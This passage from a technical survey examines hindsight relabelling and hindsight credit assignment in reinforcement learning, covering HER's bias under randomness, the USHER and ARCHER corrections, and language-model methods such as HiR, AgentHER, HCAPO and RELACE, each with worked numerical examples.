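Running the agent again on its new task, as Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues do, also tests whether the first run was lucky. Relabelling alone can't test this, because it takes the new goal from whatever happened. If an agent clicks a random link and lands on a page about tulips, HER stores the click as a successful way to find the page about tulips.

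### Credit for luck

Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, proved that HER can overrate actions whose results depend on chance. To an arbitrary finite environment, they added an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Every later state in the attempt is then the same, so any goal HER picks from those states is one the agent has reached. Other states appear as goals only in the data that HER doesn't relabel. They showed that if HER's value estimates converge, they are too high for the freeze action, for every goal and every unfrozen starting state. In an experiment with a point moving in four-dimensional space, HER failed to learn when the freeze action was available, while Q-learning without relabelling succeeded.

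Their second theorem is that HER is unbiased in a deterministic environment, where the state and the action fix the next state, provided that the agent can get from any state to any other and exploration gives every action some probability in every state. The average HER update is then a correct Q-learning step, and with finitely many states the estimates can settle only at the true values. HER can be biased when a goal chosen afterwards reveals how a random event turned out. A deterministic environment has no random events, so the goal adds no information about the next state once the state and the action are known.

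In a one-step example, a website has ten pages. A random link leads to each page with probability 0.1. A search for a named page finds it with probability 0.6 and otherwise returns an error. If the goal is page 7, the link has value 0.1 and a search for page 7 has value 0.6. The program relabels 80% of attempts with the result they reached, as Blier and Ollivier's HER runs did, and treats an error as a separate result. The other 20% keep their original goals, which are uniformly distributed and independent of the action.

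Of all clicks on the link, 0.2 × 0.1 = 2% keep page 7 as their original goal, and a tenth of those succeed. Another 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% receive page 7 as their new goal, and all of those succeed. The estimated value of the link is therefore

(0.02 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 1) / (0.02 + 0.08) = 0.82

The same calculation for the search gives

(0.02 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 1) / (0.02 + 0.48) = 0.984

The search is six times as likely to succeed as the link, but its estimate is only 1.2 times as high. For an action that succeeds with probability p, the estimate is 0.82p / (0.02 + 0.8p), which equals p only when p is 0 or 1, the deterministic case of the second theorem.

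HER ranks the two actions correctly here, but it doesn't always. Suppose the agent searches for page 7 only when page 7 is its goal, and the search works 40% of the time. All the unchanged data for the search now have page 7 as their goal, so its estimate is 0.4 / (0.2 + 0.32) = 0.77. The agent still clicks the link whatever its goal, so the link's estimate is still 0.82. HER therefore ranks the link above the search, even though the search is four times as likely to reach page 7.

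### Text and tools

The environment adds no randomness within a single written response, because the next state is just the current text plus the chosen token. The second theorem still doesn't apply exactly, because it requires every state to be reachable from every other, and a model can't delete what it has written. That requirement seems to matter mainly for making the data cover every combination of state and goal. A larger limitation is that the theorem concerns Q-learning, which neither HiR nor AgentHER uses. The theorem therefore removes the objection about randomness for single responses, but it doesn't show that those methods are unbiased.

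Luck can also enter through the judge. HiR keeps the constraints that the judge accepted, so if a response's style is borderline and the judge would accept it half the time, the style constraint stays in the new instruction only when the judge happens to accept it.

Tool calls bring back the original problem. Ding classified 25.4% of 5,000 failed ToolBench runs as tool errors, compared with 4.2% on WebArena, and attributed the difference to unreliable remote services. The rule-based version of AgentHER's failure detector rejects all runs classified as tool errors. The remaining runs include calls to an unreliable service only when it answered, so it can look as good as a reliable one.

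Scoring a whole group of attempts under one new goal, as Xu, Jiang and colleagues do with robots, restores many of the missing failures. If eight attempts all click the random link and the program takes the new goal from one of them, that attempt always succeeds and each of the other seven succeeds with probability 0.1. The average success rate is then 0.21, which is much closer to the true rate than 0.82. Leaving out the attempt that supplied the goal would give 0.1.

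### A response to a different instruction

Relabelled data are also off-policy, because the agent chose its actions for the old goal. One-step Q-learning can use such data, but methods that credit longer sequences are more prone to bias. *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Wu and Chen, 2023) isolated this problem by studying deterministic environments, where luck plays no part. Estimating value by adding up rewards over several recorded steps assumes that the agent would continue with the old actions, and the resulting bias grows with the number of steps. The bias can also help if the old actions happen to reach the new goal faster than the current policy would.

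An outcome reward for a whole response is an extreme case, because the model chose every token with the old instruction in its prompt. HiR's ratio ρ′ₜ, a token's probability under the new instruction divided by that under the old one, adjusts for this one token at a time. For a rewritten instruction fixed in advance, an exact correction would multiply the ratios of all L tokens:

w = ρ′₁ × ρ′₂ × … × ρ′_L

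If the ratio were 1.01 at each of 500 tokens, the product would be about 145. Weights like this vary enormously between responses, so using each token's own ratio is a reasonable compromise. But a token's own ratio corrects only for the choice of that token, not for the text before it, which the model might rarely have written under the new instruction. GRPO makes the same approximation, but it compares two versions of the policy that are usually close, whereas HiR's two prompts differ even before the first update.

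Multiplying all the ratios wouldn't remove the bias either, because in HiR the new instruction depends on the response. HiR keeps the constraints that the response meets and deletes the rest. Responses that break the remaining constraints are therefore never replayed with that instruction, and reweighting the replayed responses can't correct for the missing ones.

Clipping also changes the update. A replayed response has a positive advantage A, so its term for each token becomes min(ρ′ₜ, 1 + ε)A. In the Lisbon example, suppose a comma had a probability of 0.1 when the instruction banned commas and has 0.5 without the ban. Its ratio is 5, which is above the limit, so it has no effect on the update. A token with a ratio of 0.2 still has an effect, at a fifth of the normal strength. Clipping therefore drops tokens that the new instruction already makes much more likely, which limits the variance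 but adds bias.

Zhang, Yao and colleagues report that HiR clips more tokens than a method that trains on the fraction of constraints met, yet learns faster. HiR tended to clip connecting words, while the other method also clipped content words such as "plan" and "benefits". This suggests clipping does little harm in practice. However, their proof that HiR learns preferences between instructions omits clipping. It also misapplies importance sampling by keeping the policy's probability as a factor after already using it to change the sampling distribution.

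Agent transcripts are also hard to relabel because the agent's words can refer to the old goal, whereas a robot's recorded movements contain no such references. In Ding's software project example, the agent concludes that there are "no stale issues", but the rewritten request doesn't ask about them. ECHO, a method by Hu and colleagues, can rewrite the intermediate steps as well as the goal. Ding's adaptation of it scored 21.6% on WebArena with Qwen2.5-7B, about five points below AgentHER, and Ding suggests that rewriting the steps can amplify reasoning errors.

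### Imitating relabelled successes

The simplest way to use relabelled data is to train the model to reproduce each trajectory under its new goal. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, showed that this does not necessarily improve the policy. In a one-step task, a model that fits the relabelled data perfectly learns

π_new(a | g) = π_old(a) P(g | a) / P(g)

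Here π_old(a) is how often the old policy took action a, averaged over the goals it was given, and P(g | a) is the chance that action a reaches goal g. The new policy gives more weight to actions that reached the goal, but it reweights old behaviour that was mostly aimed at other goals.

Suppose the agent on the ten-page site clicks the random link half the time and searches for its goal the other half. Its success rate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 35%. If each page is equally likely to be the goal, only 5% of its actions are searches for page 7. Those searches reach page 7 in 3% of all attempts, while the link reaches it in 5%. After relabelling, the successful examples for page 7 are 62.5% clicks and 37.5% searches. An agent that imitates them succeeds 0.625 × 0.1 + 0.375 × 0.6 = 29% of the time, down from 35%.

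Imitating only real successes avoids this loss. If the agent keeps only the attempts that reached their original goal, six in seven are searches, and imitating all the kept attempts raises its success rate to 53%. Imitating successes also avoids the loss in any other one-step task with fixed success probabilities, because it gives more weight to the better actions among those the agent already took for that goal. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) studies this kind of imitation and lists DeepSeek-R1 among the systems that have used it. Eysenbach and colleagues also give a simple modification for relabelled data that guarantees improvement under some assumptions.

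AgentHER's relabelled data come from GPT-3.5-turbo, which Ding chose partly because a weaker model produces richer failures. Imitating these data gives more weight to some of that model's behaviour, but doesn't supply strategies it never used. AgentHER still improved stronger models, so the behaviour contained something useful, but this doesn't guarantee improvement on other tasks.

### Easier requests and false labels

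HiR only deletes constraints, so its new instructions are never stricter than the originals. AgentHER tells the relabeller to match the original's complexity, but its new requests can also be easier. In one ToolBench run, a user wanted a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou with a vegan menu, open on Sundays after 9 pm. The new request was for the best-rated Italian restaurant there with a vegan menu, along with its rating and opening hours. Ding notes that the trajectory satisfies the two missing constraints "vacuously".

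Such an example can be a valid success and still teach little about the constraint that caused the failure. Relabelling also produces more examples of outcomes that the agent reaches often, so the data may overrepresent easy tasks. Ding found that the new requests covered 14 of 18 groups of similar tasks, compared with 11 for the original successes. The new requests were therefore more varied, but they may also have been easier, which this comparison doesn't measure.

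False labels are a separate problem, because the trajectory doesn't satisfy the new request. In the restaurant example, the judges noted a rating of at least 4.5, which doesn't by itself show that the restaurant is the best-rated. Repeated attempts make errors more likely. If the judges would accept a false request 5% of the time and their errors are independent, allowing three attempts raises the chance of accepting one to 14%.

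Ding argues that a few false labels are tolerable. If a share p of labels is correct, each correct one brings a gain Δ and each false one does harm of at most ε, the average gain is at least

pΔ − (1 − p)ε

At the 97.1% precision measured on WebArena, the total effect would be negative only if a false label did more than 33 times as much harm as a correct one does good. At 85%, the precision without a confidence filter, the limit is about six times. This argument assumes that the judges' errors are independent. If both judges regularly overlook a wrong final summary, training reinforces the same mistake many times, and the harm could grow faster than the number of errors. A stricter filter would also discard valid requests, since annotators considered 38.7% of the rejected WebArena requests valid.

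### One trajectory under two prompts

AgentHER also trains on preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that normally compares two responses to the same prompt. DPO expresses the reward for response y to prompt x through the policy's own probabilities:

R(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The first term has the same form as the score behind implicit process rewards. Z(x) makes the probabilities of all responses to the prompt add up to 1. The terms with Z(x) cancel when two responses share a prompt, so the program never has to calculate them.

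AgentHER instead compares one trajectory τ under the new request g′ and the original request g. The difference in reward then contains the extra term

β log [Z(g′) / Z(g)]

which the published loss omits. Suppose success earns 1 and failure 0, and the reference model succeeds on half of its attempts at the new request and a tenth of those at the original. With β = 0.1, Ding's setting, the missing term is about 0.1 × ln 5 = 0.16, while the rewards differ by 1. The error is modest in this case, but it varies with how much easier the new request is. Ding calls the loss mathematically sound, but the supporting argument concerns the weights on the pairs and doesn't address this term.

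This loss also differs from ordinary DPO in that it can fall simply because τ becomes less likely under the original request. In ordinary DPO, two responses to one prompt compete for the same probability. Making τ less likely is reasonable if it failed the request, but the probability may move to other failed attempts. The pairs still helped in Ding's ablation, so the contrast seems useful even though DPO's derivation doesn't justify it.

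### ARCHER and USHER

*ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) proposed an early correction for HER and is unrelated to ArCHer, the turn-level method for language agents. Lanka and Wu describe the bias as the assumption that the policy would have taken the same action if given the new goal. To correct it, they multiply real and relabelled rewards by different constants, so that the relabelled rewards are higher. For example, if the penalty is −1 for each step before success, the method might halve the penalties in relabelled data.

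ARCHER generally learned faster than HER on two simulated tasks, in which a robot arm reaches for a target or flicks a spinner into position, though HER caught up in some experiments. Reversing ARCHER's two constants slowed learning. ARCHER adds almost no computation, but someone has to choose the constants.

Giving relabelled successes a larger reward than real ones does not correct for luck. If relabelled successes on the ten-page site earn 2 and real ones earn 1, the estimates for the link and the search become 1.62 and 1.94. Both are further than before from the true values of 0.1 and 0.6, and their ratio is still 1.2. One-step Q-learning also does not need the policy to prefer the recorded action, so the faster learning may come from the stronger reward signal rather than from removing a bias.

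Blier and Ollivier developed an unbiased method for random environments, but its higher variance was costly. It failed to learn a box-pushing task that HER solves easily. Schramm, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *USHER*, instead kept HER's relabelled goals and corrected their weights. In relabelled data, a next state s′ appears too often if it makes the chosen goal more likely. Let f(g | s, a) be the probability that relabelling picks goal g after action a in state s, and f(g | s′) the same probability once the next state is known. USHER mixes relabelled goals with a share α of goals drawn independently, and gives each example the weight

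W = f(g | s, a) / [α f(g | s, a) + (1 − α) f(g | s′)]

The independent goals are essential because they bring back failures, which relabelled data alone would leave out.

Suppose half the examples for each action and goal on the ten-page site have independent goals. A successful click on the link then gets a weight of 0.1 / (0.05 + 0.5) = 0.18, and an unsuccessful one gets 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. For the search, the weights are 0.75 for a success and 2 for a failure. Schramm and colleagues also limit the weights to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c to reduce variance, which brings back some of the bias.

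| Estimate | Random link | Search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| No weights | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Full weights | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Weights limited with c = 1 | 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Weights limited with c = 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.70 |

Schramm and colleagues got the best performance with c at about 0.3 and found that the remaining bias was negligible in most of their environments when c was above 1. The example is harsher than those environments because a single random event decides the outcome.

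In the USHER paper's tests, HER took a short path with a 75% risk of disabling the robot, while USHER learned to take the safe one. With a simulated robot that throws a ball in uncertain wind, USHER succeeded 75% of the time and HER 55%. On a physical robot that had to drive around obstacles, USHER reached six of ten goals and HER four, but there were too few trials to establish a difference. USHER matched HER on deterministic robot-arm tasks, so the correction did not noticeably slow learning there. USHER needed about 2.5 times as many neural-network evaluations per update as HER.

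These tests of ARCHER and USHER involved robots and small artificial tasks, not language models. Zhang, Yao and colleagues wrote in 2025 that researchers had not yet explored earlier methods based on HER in reinforcement learning for language models, and neither HiR nor AgentHER uses either correction. ARCHER would be easy to adapt, and HiR already gives replayed responses extra weight. USHER would be harder to adapt because it needs an estimate of how likely relabelling is to produce each goal, and a way to sample goals independently of what happened. When the goals are written requests, the estimate and the sampling would both probably require another model. USHER's proof also assumes that the agent can see the full state, which is often untrue of an agent using websites and remote tools.

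## Hindsight ratios: the theory

Hindsight credit assignment uses a trajectory's outcome to judge each action, without changing the goal as hindsight relabelling does. In *Hindsight Credit Assignment*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and colleagues (2019) proposed comparing how often the policy takes an action with how often that action appears among attempts that had a particular outcome. If an agent sends a query in half of all attempts but in two-thirds of the successful ones, the query raises the chance of success. If the two shares are equal, the query makes no difference on average.

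### From Bayes' rule to the value of an action

Let P(a | h, r) be the probability of action a among attempts from context h that end with outcome r. The hindsight ratio divides this by the policy's ordinary probability of the action:

ρᵣ(a) = P(a | h, r) / π(a | h)

By Bayes' rule, P(a | h, r) = π(a | h) P(r | h, a) / P(r | h). Dividing both sides by π(a | h) gives

ρᵣ(a) = P(r | h, a) / P(r | h)

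For a 0-or-1 reward, the hindsight ratio is Q/V given success and (1 − Q)/(1 − V) given failure, where Q is the action value and V is the value before the action.

In the two-query example, 60 of every 100 attempts succeed, and 40 of those 60 used query A. Conditioning on success therefore raises A's probability from 0.5 to 0.667.

| Query | Probability before the outcome | Probability given success | Ratio given success | Probability given failure | Ratio given failure |
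| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 0.667 | 1.33 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 1.5 |

Multiplying the success ratios by the starting value of 0.6 recovers the action values, 0.8 and 0.4. Subtracting 1 from each ratio before multiplying gives the advantages, +0.2 and −0.2.

A model that imitated its own successful attempts would learn the probabilities given success. Harutyunyan and colleagues use these probabilities only to assign credit, not to choose actions.

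The ratio describes an average effect, so query A has a ratio of 1.33 in every success, including those that query B would also have reached. Zhang likewise argues that in hindsight methods for language models, knowing the outcome does not by itself separate luck from causal contribution.

### The logarithm of the ratio

Taking logarithms turns the success ratio into a difference:

log ρ(a) = log Q(h, a) − log V(h)

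This is the change in the log probability of success, a counterpart of the change in predicted return that RUDDER uses. It is ln(0.8/0.6) = +0.29 for query A and ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 for query B.

The two advantages average zero, but the two logarithms average −0.06. A logarithm falls more steeply below 1 than it rises above 1, so a loss of 0.2 changes it more than a gain of 0.2 does. *GraphHCA* (Zhu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) proves that the average log ratio is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and the hindsight probabilities. This divergence measures how far apart two distributions are and is never negative, so the average log ratio is zero only when all the available actions are equally likely to succeed.

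If each action receives only its own log ratio, the −0.06 is the same for both queries and drops out of the expected gradient. This is no longer true if an action also receives the log ratios of later steps. An action that leads to ten more decisions like this one would have its credit reduced by about 0.6 on average, more than the reduction query B gets for being worse. Normalising credit across different positions causes a similar distortion. The log ratio therefore needs a baseline, which is its average over the actions available at that point. Subtracting it gives +0.35 and −0.35.

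Log ratios also measure relative change. An action that raises the chance of success from 0.05 to 0.10 has a ratio of 2, while one that raises it from 0.5 to 0.8 has a ratio of 1.6, although it adds six times as much to the probability of success.

Taking the logarithm after the environment responds can reverse the order of two actions. Suppose a risky search leads equally often to a position worth 0.9 and one worth 0.1, so its action value is 0.5. Its average log value is log 0.3, so a safe search that always leads to a position worth 0.4 would get more credit.

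### Which returns the ratio multiplies

The ratio gives an unbiased estimate of an action's value through the identity

Q(h, a) = E[ρ_R(a) R | h]

The average for each action covers all trajectories from h, whichever action the agent took. Every success therefore counts as 1.33 in the average for query A and 0.67 in the average for query B, and every failure counts as 0. Since 60% of attempts succeed, the averages are 0.8 and 0.4. One trajectory can inform the estimates for every available action, which Harutyunyan and colleagues present as a main attraction of the method.

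A common mistake is to multiply an action's ratio by the return of the trajectory that took it, as Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026) do in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. Query A succeeds 80% of the time, so its average becomes 1.33 × 0.8 = 1.07, but a probability of success can't exceed 1. Query B's average becomes 0.67 × 0.4 = 0.27. These averages still rank the two queries correctly, but their values are wrong.

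The general form follows from a short calculation, which is not a result from these papers. Among trajectories that took action a, the return averages Q and the success ratio is Q/V, so the product averages

Q²/V = V + 2(Q − V) + (Q − V)²/V

The action's chance of success counts twice, once in the ratio and once in the choice of trajectories. Squaring it preserves the order of the actions. When the advantage Q − V is small, this double counting roughly doubles it, and a lower learning rate could compensate. The distortion can be much larger when success is rare. If V = 0.1 and Q = 0.5, the product of the ratio and the return averages 2.5, which is 2.4 above the value instead of 0.4. Training would then give too much weight to rare breakthroughs compared with other decisions.

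Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, warn about the same error. When there are too many actions to score them all, a program can score one drawn at random from the policy, but the estimate is biased unless the draw is independent of the action that produced the outcome. Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TreeHCA*, also specify that the ratio multiplies returns sampled under the ordinary policy.

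Harutyunyan and colleagues give a separate formula for the action that the agent actually took, with the ratio inverted:

A(h, a) = E[(1 − 1/ρ_R(a)) R | h, a]

A success after query A now receives a credit of 1 − 0.75 = +0.25, and a success after query B receives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Failures receive zero. The average credits are 0.8 × 0.25 = +0.2 for A and 0.4 × (−0.5) = −0.2 for B, which are the correct values. A success after query B makes B less likely because the agent would have succeeded more often with its usual mix of queries. The standard deviation of A's credit is 0.1, compared with 0.4 for the outcome minus a baseline.

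This version requires every return possible from h to also be possible after the action. *Would I have gotten that reward?* (Meulemans, Schug and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily that condition fails with an example in which an agent chooses an option worth 1 with probability 2/3 and an option worth −2 with probability 1/3. The true advantages are +1 and −2, but the formula gives +1/3 and −4/3. With 0-or-1 rewards, an action that can never succeed always has a return of zero, so it gets zero credit even though its advantage is −V. The first identity doesn't have this problem.

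### Learning the ratio

These calculations use exact probabilities, which a training program has to estimate. Harutyunyan and colleagues train a classifier to predict the action from the context and the outcome. This turns credit assignment into supervised learning, as Alipov, Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2021) explain in *Towards Practical Credit Assignment for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Harutyunyan and colleagues expect the classifier to be easier to learn than a model of the environment, because there are usually far fewer actions than states. That argument is weaker for language agents, whose actions can be any text. The correct probabilities also change whenever the policy changes, and errors in the estimates can bias the gradient.

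With a single 0-or-1 outcome, the exact hindsight ratio adds no information beyond the success rates. Counting how many successes used query A takes the same data as counting how often query A succeeded. Any saving in data must come from a classifier that generalises better than a value network would, or from tasks with several separate rewards.

Harutyunyan and colleagues tested two versions, one conditioned on a later state and one on the return, in three small artificial tasks with 100 runs each. In the first, the agent could walk along a chain of states or jump straight to the goal. When the policy rarely jumped, the state version estimated the jump's advantage more accurately than ordinary policy-gradient methods because it also learned from the walks.

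In the second case, the first action determined the final reward, but the states in between looked identical and gave random rewards. The state version performed best under this noise. The return version did no better than the standard method, because the noise was part of the return it had to model.

In the third task, which had two actions with overlapping rewards, both versions learned faster than the standard method. When the experimenters hid which state the agent had reached, only the return version still learned faster.

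Hindsight ratios do not always reduce variance. *Variance Reduced Advantage Estimation with δ Hindsight Credit Assignment* (Young, 2019) describes a choice between two actions that lead to different states but always to a total reward of zero. Ordinary returns give both actions zero credit every time. The state version gives +1 to whichever action the agent took and −1 to the other. These credits are correct on average, but they add noise that ordinary returns don't have here, because the later state reveals the action without helping to predict the reward.

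### Outcomes that record too much

Language models are an extreme case of this problem. The final state is the full text, which contains every token the model chose. Given that text, each chosen token has probability 1, so its ratio is 1/π(a | h). A token with an original probability of 0.01 gets a ratio of 100, and one with 0.99 gets 1.01, regardless of what either contributed. Almost every action looks necessary because changing it would have changed the text.

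Meulemans and colleagues prove that the state version then reduces to REINFORCE. The gradient estimate adds up ∇π(a | h) ρ(a) R over all actions. The ratio is 1/π for the action taken and zero for the rest, so the sum becomes

R ∇π(a | h) / π(a | h) = R ∇log π(a | h)

The estimate is still unbiased, but conditioning on the final state does not improve it. The problem is milder when different actions sometimes lead to the same state.

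Their method, counterfactual contribution analysis (COCOA), conditions on less. It describes the outcome by the reward itself, or by learned features of the object that gave the reward. For an outcome u, the contribution of an action is

w(a, u) = P(a | h, u) / π(a | h) − 1

Given success, this is +0.33 for query A and −0.33 for query B. The gradient estimate is unbiased if the ratios are exact and u contains everything needed to predict the reward. For a single decision followed by a single final reward, Meulemans and colleagues also prove that extra detail in u never lowers the variance. Conditioning on the reward alone gives the lowest variance of any COCOA estimator, and the variance of REINFORCE is the upper limit.

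The two-query example with a single logistic weight shows the size of the effect. All four estimates below average 0.1, the true gradient.

| Credit for the query | Variance of the gradient estimate |
| --- | --- |
| Raw outcome, or ratio given the full transcript | 0.14 |
| Outcome minus the baseline of 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Inverted ratio, for the query sent | 0.009 |
| Ratio given success or failure, for both queries | 0.007 |

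The last two rows assume exact ratios, so they show the best these formulas can do and not what a trained classifier would achieve.

Meulemans and colleagues tested COCOA on a one-dimensional track. The agent can pick up a key at the first step. It then passes apples of varying value and, if it has the key, can open a door to a treasure at the end. With 100 steps between key and door, COCOA learned to fetch the treasure in fewer episodes than REINFORCE, methods with learned values, and both of Harutyunyan's versions. The state version did poorly even with exact ratios. The state records whether the agent has the key, so the method credited the key for every apple, and the resulting noise hid the treasure's signal.

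COCOA could learn that the key has no effect on the apples and ignore their rewards. Conditioning on the reward alone worked less well when the treasure had the same numerical value as some of the apples, but learned features still distinguished them. These results probably overstate how much COCOA would help an agent with one outcome reward, because that agent has no side rewards like the apples to filter out.

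COCOA's credits also don't decompose the return. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) notes that they are zero for actions without a causal effect but don't add up to the total return.

### Hindsight that excludes the action

Mesnard and colleagues let the baseline use detailed information from the future, but only if that information reveals nothing about the action being credited. In their example, Alice plays football badly but wins alongside Megan, a strong player she had never met. Alice could not have known how good Megan was, so an ordinary baseline assumes an average teammate and the win reinforces Alice's mistakes. If the baseline includes Megan's skill, the win is expected and Alice's play gets little credit.

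Let Φ be a summary of what happened later. Their method, counterfactual credit assignment (CCA), gives an action the credit

R − V(h, Φ)

where V(h, Φ) is the expected return given both the context and the summary. If Φ is independent of the action given h, the gradient is unbiased, and the variance of the credit is no higher than with the ordinary baseline V(h).

Suppose that in the two-query example the search service is healthy half the time, and the agent only later discovers whether it was. A's success rate is 1.0 when the service is healthy and 0.6 when it is not, while B's is 0.6 and 0.2, so they still average 0.8 and 0.4. The baseline becomes 0.8 when the service is healthy and 0.4 when it is not. The average credits remain +0.2 and −0.2, but the variance falls from 0.16 to 0.12 for A and from 0.24 to 0.20 for B.

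If the summary also revealed the query, the baseline would depend on the action and could bias the credit. CCA therefore trains one network to write the summary and another to predict the action from it, and penalises the first network whenever the second predicts the action better than the policy's own probabilities do.

Mesnard and colleagues also give a formula that allows any summary, provided that it never rules out an action the policy could have taken. It divides the baseline by the hindsight ratio:

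R − V(h, Φ) × π(a | h) / P(a | h, Φ)

If Φ is the return, V(h, Φ) equals R and the formula becomes Harutyunyan's inverted version. If Φ is independent of the action, the ratio is 1 and the formula becomes CCA. Harutyunyan's method corrects for the information the future contains about the action, whereas CCA removes that information beforehand.

The benefit is large when the return depends mostly on luck. In one version of the key-and-door task, each of ten apples is worth 1 in some episodes and 10 in others, and the door is worth 1. An agent that collects every apple has an ordinary baseline of 55, so picking up the key and opening the door gets a credit of +46 in a lucky episode and −44 in an unlucky one. If the baseline includes the apples' value in that episode, the credit is +1 in both. CCA learned this task quickly, while a standard method needed about three billion steps to open the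 door 80% of the time.

In a version where every apple was worth 1, CCA and the standard method solved the task, but both of Harutyunyan's versions struggled. Mesnard and colleagues suggest that errors in the learned classifiers caused this. CCA has a similar weakness. In a simpler task, it did worse with almost no random noise than with more, because its summary still contained traces of the action and the agent attributed part of its own effect to chance. Weakening the penalty on these traces made performance much worse.

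## Hindsight ratios estimated by the language model

The classifier that Harutyunyan and colleagues used to estimate hindsight ratios is difficult to train when an action can be any text. A simpler method is to put the outcome in a language model's prompt and use teacher forcing to compute the probability that the model assigns to an action it has already taken. HCAPO (Hindsight Credit Assignment Policy Optimization) and RELACE both do this. GraphHCA uses success rates instead, and TreeHCA uses the likelihood of a known answer.

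| Method | What stands in for the ratio | Added computation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HCAPO | The action's score given the outcome, divided by the average of such scores in the same attempt | 8.3% of training time |
| RELACE | The action's score given the final observation, divided by its score under the original prompt | 8.0% of training time |
| GraphHCA | The estimated chance of success after the action, divided by the chance before it | 0.06% of training time |
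| TreeHCA | The likelihood of the reference answer after the turn, divided by its likelihood before it | 9% to 11% more training time than a rival tree method |

### The outcome in the prompt

Tan and colleagues add the final state of a successful attempt to the agent's prompt and run the current model over each action in that attempt. For an action of L tokens y₁ to y_L, taken in context h, HCAPO's score is

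S⁺ = exp[ (1/5L) Σⱼ log π(yⱼ | h, outcome, y<ⱼ) ]

Without the 5, this would be the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The 5 flattens the scores, raising a geometric mean of 0.5 to 0.87, although Tan and colleagues call it a sharpening temperature. At this stage the model only scores the recorded actions and generates nothing new, although Zhang describes HCAPO as generating alternative continuations for each turn.

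The weight for step t is its score divided by the average score over the attempt, within limits:

wₜ = clip(S⁺ₜ / mean(S⁺), 0.8, 1.2)

The average is meant to replace the action's original probability. Tan and colleagues justify it with the law of total probability, which recovers that probability by averaging over outcomes:

π(a | h) = Σᵣ P(r | h) P(a | h, r)

In the two-query example, this gives 0.6 × 0.667 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5, the original probability of query A. This sum covers every possible outcome for one action in one context. HCAPO instead averages over different actions in different contexts, all under the same outcome, so its average can equal the original probability only by coincidence.

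The error remains even if the model's hindsight probabilities are perfect. Suppose an attempt used query A and then answered correctly. Given success, query A has probability 0.667 and a correct answer has probability 1, so their average is 0.833. Ignoring the temperature, query A gets a weight of 0.667 / 0.833 = 0.8, although its true ratio is 1.33. HCAPO would therefore treat the better query as less useful than average.

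Without the right denominator, the score also favours actions that were already common. If the agent sent query A 10% of the time and query B 90% of the time, A would account for 18% of successes and B for 82%, so B would score higher even though A is twice as likely to succeed. Dividing by the original probabilities gives 1.82 for A and 0.91 for B, which correctly ranks A higher.

### Scoring the same action twice

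Chakrabarti and Indurthi identify this missing denominator in HCAPO and calculate it directly. RELACE scores each action under the original prompt (S) and under a hindsight prompt (S⁺), using plain geometric means. It then takes the ratio uₜ = S⁺ₜ / Sₜ and scales it by the attempt's average:

wₜ = clip(uₜ / mean(u), 0.8, 1.2)

Suppose a successful shopping agent searches for a product, opens some irrelevant reviews and then buys the product. The search query has four tokens, with these illustrative probabilities:

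| Prompt | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Geometric mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| With the outcome | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.79 |

HCAPO uses only the bottom row, whose fifth root is 0.954. RELACE uses both rows and gets 0.79 / 0.62 = 1.28. If the reviews have geometric means of 0.90 before and 0.70 after, and the purchase has 0.98 in both cases, the weights are:

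| Action | HCAPO score | HCAPO weight | RELACE ratio | RELACE weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | 0.954 | 0.99 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| Reviews | 0.931 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Purchase | 0.996 | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

HCAPO gives the most weight to the purchase, which was almost certain anyway, while RELACE gives the most to the search, the only action that becomes more likely once the outcome is known.

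RELACE's two prompts differ in the task as well as the outcome, because the hindsight prompt replaces the original task with an instruction to reach the exact final observation. In one of Chakrabarti and Indurthi's examples, the task is to cool a potato and put it on the dining table. If the final observation mentions only the potato on the table, the hindsight prompt contains no reason to visit the fridge, so this essential step may get a low ratio.

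This change of prompt seems to have a large effect in the training logs. During the first 50 training steps on WebShop, actions had an average score of 0.92 under the original prompt and 0.28 under the hindsight prompt. Over steps 151 to 200, the averages were 0.92 and 0.69. If both probabilities were exact, adding the true outcome could not lower the log-probability of the recorded actions on average. Dividing by the attempt's average removes the drop only if it affects every action equally.

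Chakrabarti and Indurthi acknowledge that their scores are proxies for the exact hindsight probabilities, that the theory does not make the resulting estimate unbiased, and that the weights do not measure causal contribution. Neither paper compares its weights with success rates from restarts, a direct check that Kazemnejad and colleagues applied to value networks.

### From the ratio to the credit

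HCAPO and RELACE both use the weight to adjust the discounted outcome of the attempt:

Qₜ = wₜ γ^(T−t) R

Here T is the number of steps and R is the outcome reward. HCAPO subtracts a group average, divides by the standard deviation and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO credit. RELACE compares only actions from matching states, as GiGPO does, and then adds the GRPO credit.

Because R comes from the attempt that took the action, an accurate ratio would count the action's chance of success twice, as the previous section showed. Restricting the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2 limits this error but also removes real differences between actions. Queries A and B would get ratios of 1.2 and 0.8 instead of 1.33 and 0.67, and an action that tripled the chance of success would get the same ratio as one that raised it by a fifth. Some limit is reasonable, because *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li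 and colleagues, 2026) proves that the exact ratio's variance can be arbitrarily large.

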